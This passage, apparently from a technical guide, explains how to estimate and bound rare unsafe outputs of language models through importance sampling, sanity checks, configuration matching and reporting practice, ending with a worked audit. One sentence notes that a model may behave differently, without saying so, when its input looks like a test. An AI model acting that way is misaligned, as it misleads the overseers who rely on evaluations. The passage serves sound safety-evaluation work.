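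The first check is to run the same code, with the same budget, on events whose probability the evaluator can find another way. Single tokens are convenient because the step-by-step sum that Yang and colleagues used gives accurate reference values down to about one in a billion. A milder version of the harm also works if it is common enough to count in direct samples. The test events should cover a wide range of rarity, because in Yang and colleagues' tests the text-rewriting method was accurate for moderately common events but never found the rarest ones.

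Such tests expose programming errors and badly tuned methods. Yang and colleagues' own method gave estimates that were far too low when the penalty for moving away from the audited model was too weak. Without reference values to reveal the error, the model would have seemed safer than it was.

Importance sampling comes with a free test of this kind. If the proposal can produce everything the audited model can, the weights of all replies, safe and unsafe, should average 1:

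Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = Σ P(y) = 1.

An average of 30 almost certainly means a mistake, such as sampling at one temperature and computing the weights at another. An average near 1 is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right. In the earlier example, hedged replies contribute only nine millionths of the total, so the average would stay near 1 even if the sample missed them all.

A method tuned on its own test events will look better than it is. For *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu developed their method on four prompt distributions and finalised it before trying the other four. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government AI bodies similarly suggest using 70–80% of test items for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

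Passing these tests doesn't show that the method works on the harm itself. For example, a proposal that covers every way of producing the word "connect" may still miss half the ways of helping with fraud.

### Repeating the run and changing the method

Next, the evaluator should repeat the whole procedure with new random numbers, including the construction of the proposal. Repeating only the final sampling doesn't show how much the estimate varies between training runs. Yang and colleagues drew 64,000 texts for each event, enough for 500 estimates of 128 texts each, but all 500 used the same trained proposal, so their spread doesn't include the variation that retraining would cause.

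The evaluator should average the repeated estimates, including zeros and outliers. In the hedged-reply example, the median would stay ten times too low no matter how many runs there were, and so would the average if the evaluator discarded the rare runs with huge estimates.

Repeating an estimate shows how much it varies between runs, but can't reveal an error that every run shares. Parulekar and Liu found that their estimates for a given token varied much less between runs than the errors did between tokens. In a starker case from Liu and colleagues, the spread of five runs of twisted sequential Monte Carlo on the hate and harassment request implies a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.3%, while direct sampling gave 3.8%.

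A method that searches differently is more likely to reveal such an error. For the illegal-goods request, 0.25% of directly sampled replies were harmful. Two versions of Weighted Ensemble estimated 0.31% and 0.40%, the steered proposal 0.57%, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo zero. None of these four estimates had an effective sample size above 1.6 harmful replies per run, which is another reason not to rely on any one of them.

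When two unbiased methods disagree, the higher estimate usually deserves more attention, because an unbiased estimate is rarely far too high but can easily be far too low. Suppose one method gives 10⁻⁶ and another gives 10⁻⁴. By Markov's inequality, the chance that either estimate is more than 40 times too high is at most 5%. So, with 95% confidence, the true probability is at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the lower estimate is too low. Methods that agree may still both miss the same harm, especially if they use the same judge or steer the model in the same direction.

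### Enlarging the budget

A larger run may include important replies that a smaller one missed. An estimate that drifts downwards for a long time and then jumps is a warning sign of this. In the hedged-reply example, one hedged reply among 10,000 samples would raise the estimate from about 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁴. That is far above the true value of 10⁻⁵, but the jump shows that rare replies with large weights matter and that the earlier estimate was less precise than it seemed.

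Jumps also occur in direct sampling, where they are less alarming. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the confidence interval for one prompt as samples accumulated, and the interval moved abruptly when harmful replies appeared. Finding one unsafe reply in 100,000 instead of none raises the 95% upper limit from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The absence of a jump is weak evidence, because going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises the chance of seeing a hedged reply only from 0.1% to 1%. The evaluator should also plan the larger run in advance, since stopping when the result looks good invalidates the usual confidence limits.

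### Matching the deployed system

An estimate can pass all of these checks even if the audit tested the wrong system or settings. With the same model and prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

The prompt format, system prompt, decoding settings and filters should therefore be the ones users get. If the product replaces blocked replies with a refusal, a harmful reply that the filter would block counts as zero in both direct and importance sampling. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that companies hosting the same model may store its weights at different precision, and that a wrongly configured chat template can change the model's behaviour without clearly affecting the average score. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider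 groups requests for processing. The guidance recommends a small trial run and a comparison with published scores, which take little enough work to do before the main sampling starts.

Even when the settings match, a model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. According to the guidance, it may do this without mentioning it. Prompts from real traffic look less like tests than benchmark questions do, but they can't show how people will use the system next month.

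### Why reweighting supports "at least" but not "at most"

By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate is rarely far too high, so the evaluator can divide it by 20 and report the result as a lower limit with 95% confidence.

A low estimate, even zero, doesn't put an upper limit on the true probability, because rare overestimates can balance any number of underestimates. Using importance sampling, Angell and colleagues got exactly zero for Qwen2.5 7B on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 14% for one paraphrase of it. The rule of three would give an upper limit if the zero came from direct samples, but samples from an altered model may not include the unsafe replies that the original model could give.

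An upper limit becomes possible if the evaluator can prove that no unsafe reply has an importance weight above some number M. Then

p ≤ M × r,

where r is the probability that the proposal produces an unsafe reply. If 1,000 samples from the proposal are all safe, r is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, so p is at most 0.003 × M. When M is 10, as in the mixture with a tenth of the original model, the limit is 3%. When M is 0.01, it is 3 × 10⁻⁵, as good as 100,000 clean direct samples.

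To prove that M is 0.01, the evaluator has to know that the proposal makes every unsafe reply at least 100 times as likely as the model does. This is easy for coins. In the earlier example of at least 90 heads in 100 flips, exactly 90 heads has the largest weight, about 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁶. Since r can't exceed 1, the probability can't exceed that weight, which is about seven times the true value. For a language model, the evaluator can compute the weight of any sampled reply, but not the largest weight among the unsafe replies that weren't sampled.

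### What each method allows an auditor to claim

In the table, L and U are the lower and upper limits that the method produces. All the claims are about outputs that the judge would label unsafe.

| Method | What the auditor can say | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact summation | "The probability is exactly p" | Network weights, for a model and judge with suitable structure |
| BEAVER | "It is certainly between L and U" | Next-token probabilities |
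| Search that adds up the unsafe outputs it finds | "It is certainly at least L" | Next-token probabilities, and internal activity for some searches |
| Direct sampling | "It is between L and U, with 95% confidence", plus a best estimate | Outputs only |
| Importance sampling | "It is at least L, with 95% confidence", plus a best estimate; "at most U" only with a proven limit on the importance weights | Each reply's probability under both models, and usually the network weights to build the proposal |
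| Weighted Ensemble | "It is at least L, with 95% confidence", plus a best estimate | Continuations of partial replies, and internal activity for the best version |
| Annealed importance sampling, for listed outputs of an energy-based model | "It is at most U, with 95% confidence", plus a best estimate | The energy function |
| Text rewriting, recombined activations or extrapolation | A best estimate only | Outputs, token probabilities or internal activity, depending on the method |

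For the energy-based model, the auditor can add the lower bound "at least L" to the finding by running the ladder of intermediate distributions downwards from an exact sample, as in bidirectional Monte Carlo.

An auditor's access to the model matters most when harms are rare. An outside auditor who sees only outputs can use direct sampling to set an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe output, but the lower limit stays at zero until one appears. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal distributions might require only the ability to start a model's reply and see its next-token scores. A developer could then allow importance sampling without sharing the model's weights.

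### Reporting guidance

Official guidance on reporting covers only part of this problem. In its guidance document, the International Network asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, check automated judges against human ratings on a representative sample, and keep full logs. It also asks them to record the model version, provider, sampling settings, code version and whether safeguards were on. But the document mainly covers capability tests. It explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as well as the interpretation of results. It builds on draft practices that NIST, the US standards agency, released in January 2026 as *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

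NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, makes a distinction that is especially useful for rare-event audits. A model's performance on a fixed set of questions needs a different interval from its performance on the wider population those questions represent. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from real traffic, samples 100 replies to each, and finds nothing unsafe. With 95% confidence, the average probability of harm on those 1,000 prompts is at most 0.003%. The limit for all traffic is 0.3%, which is 100 times higher, because a few prompts might always produce harm and a sample of 1,000 could miss them. If the evaluator instead sampled one reply to each of 100,000 prompts and found nothing unsafe, the 0.003% limit would apply to all traffic.

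NIST also recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question, provided evaluators disclose the assumptions. These models can narrow the intervals on ordinary benchmarks, but if every reply was safe, they have no variation to explain.

An audit should state whether its confidence limit is one-sided or two-sided. For 100,000 clean samples, the two-sided formula that Nazeri and colleagues use gives an upper limit of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, while the one-sided formula gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. Both are correct, but a developer shouldn't compare one model's one-sided limit with another's two-sided limit.

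### A worked audit

Suppose an assistant writes 10 million outputs a day. The evaluator draws 100,000 prompts from its recent traffic and has the deployed system answer each one once. The judge flags none of the answers, so the probability of an unsafe output is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, with 95% confidence.

The evaluator then builds an altered model, fixes all its settings, and does a fresh importance-sampling run on new prompts from the same traffic. The prompts' probabilities cancel out of the weights because both models receive the same mix of prompts. The estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing by 20 gives a lower limit of 10⁻⁷, also with 95% confidence.

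| | Probability | Unsafe outputs per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Best estimate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
| Upper limit | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 |

Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, and the joint confidence is at least 90%, whether or not the two runs are independent. For a joint confidence of 95%, the evaluator would allow each limit a 2.5% chance of error, and the range would widen to between 0.5 and 370 outputs a day. These limits apply to the long-run average. If the true average were one a day, about 37% of days would have no unsafe outputs.

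The two runs are consistent. If the true probability were 2 × 10⁻⁶, 100,000 direct samples would all be safe 82% of the time. That agreement doesn't confirm the best estimate, because they would still all be safe 37% of the time if the true probability were five times higher.

The same samples could have given a better lower limit if the evaluator had decided beforehand to split the importance-sampling run into five independent batches. Suppose the batches gave estimates of 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 in a million. Dividing the smallest by 1.82 gives a lower limit of about 9 × 10⁻⁷, or nine unsafe outputs a day instead of one. Improving the upper limit takes more direct sampling. If 300,000 direct samples were all safe, the upper limit would fall to 100 unsafe outputs a day, but if the best estimate is right, there is only a 55% chance that all of them would be safe.

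The evaluator might word the finding like this:

> The judge would label an average of between 1 and 300 of the system's 10 million daily outputs unsafe, given traffic like that of the sampled week and the current model, settings and filters. This range has a confidence level of at least 90%. The best estimate is 20 a day, but it will be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of unsafe output.

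The confidence figure assumes that the direct samples are independent, that the sample sizes were chosen in advance, and that the altered model's settings were final before the fresh run. It covers only what the judge detects. If the judge catches half of all unsafe outputs, the upper limit for real harm doubles to 600 a day. False alarms can make the lower limit too high, since a single harmless reply with a large weight could account for most of the estimate. People should therefore read the flagged replies from the importance-sampling run, starting with the largest weights, and count any false alarms as zero. The recalculated estimate, divided by 20, is then a valid lower limit on real harm.
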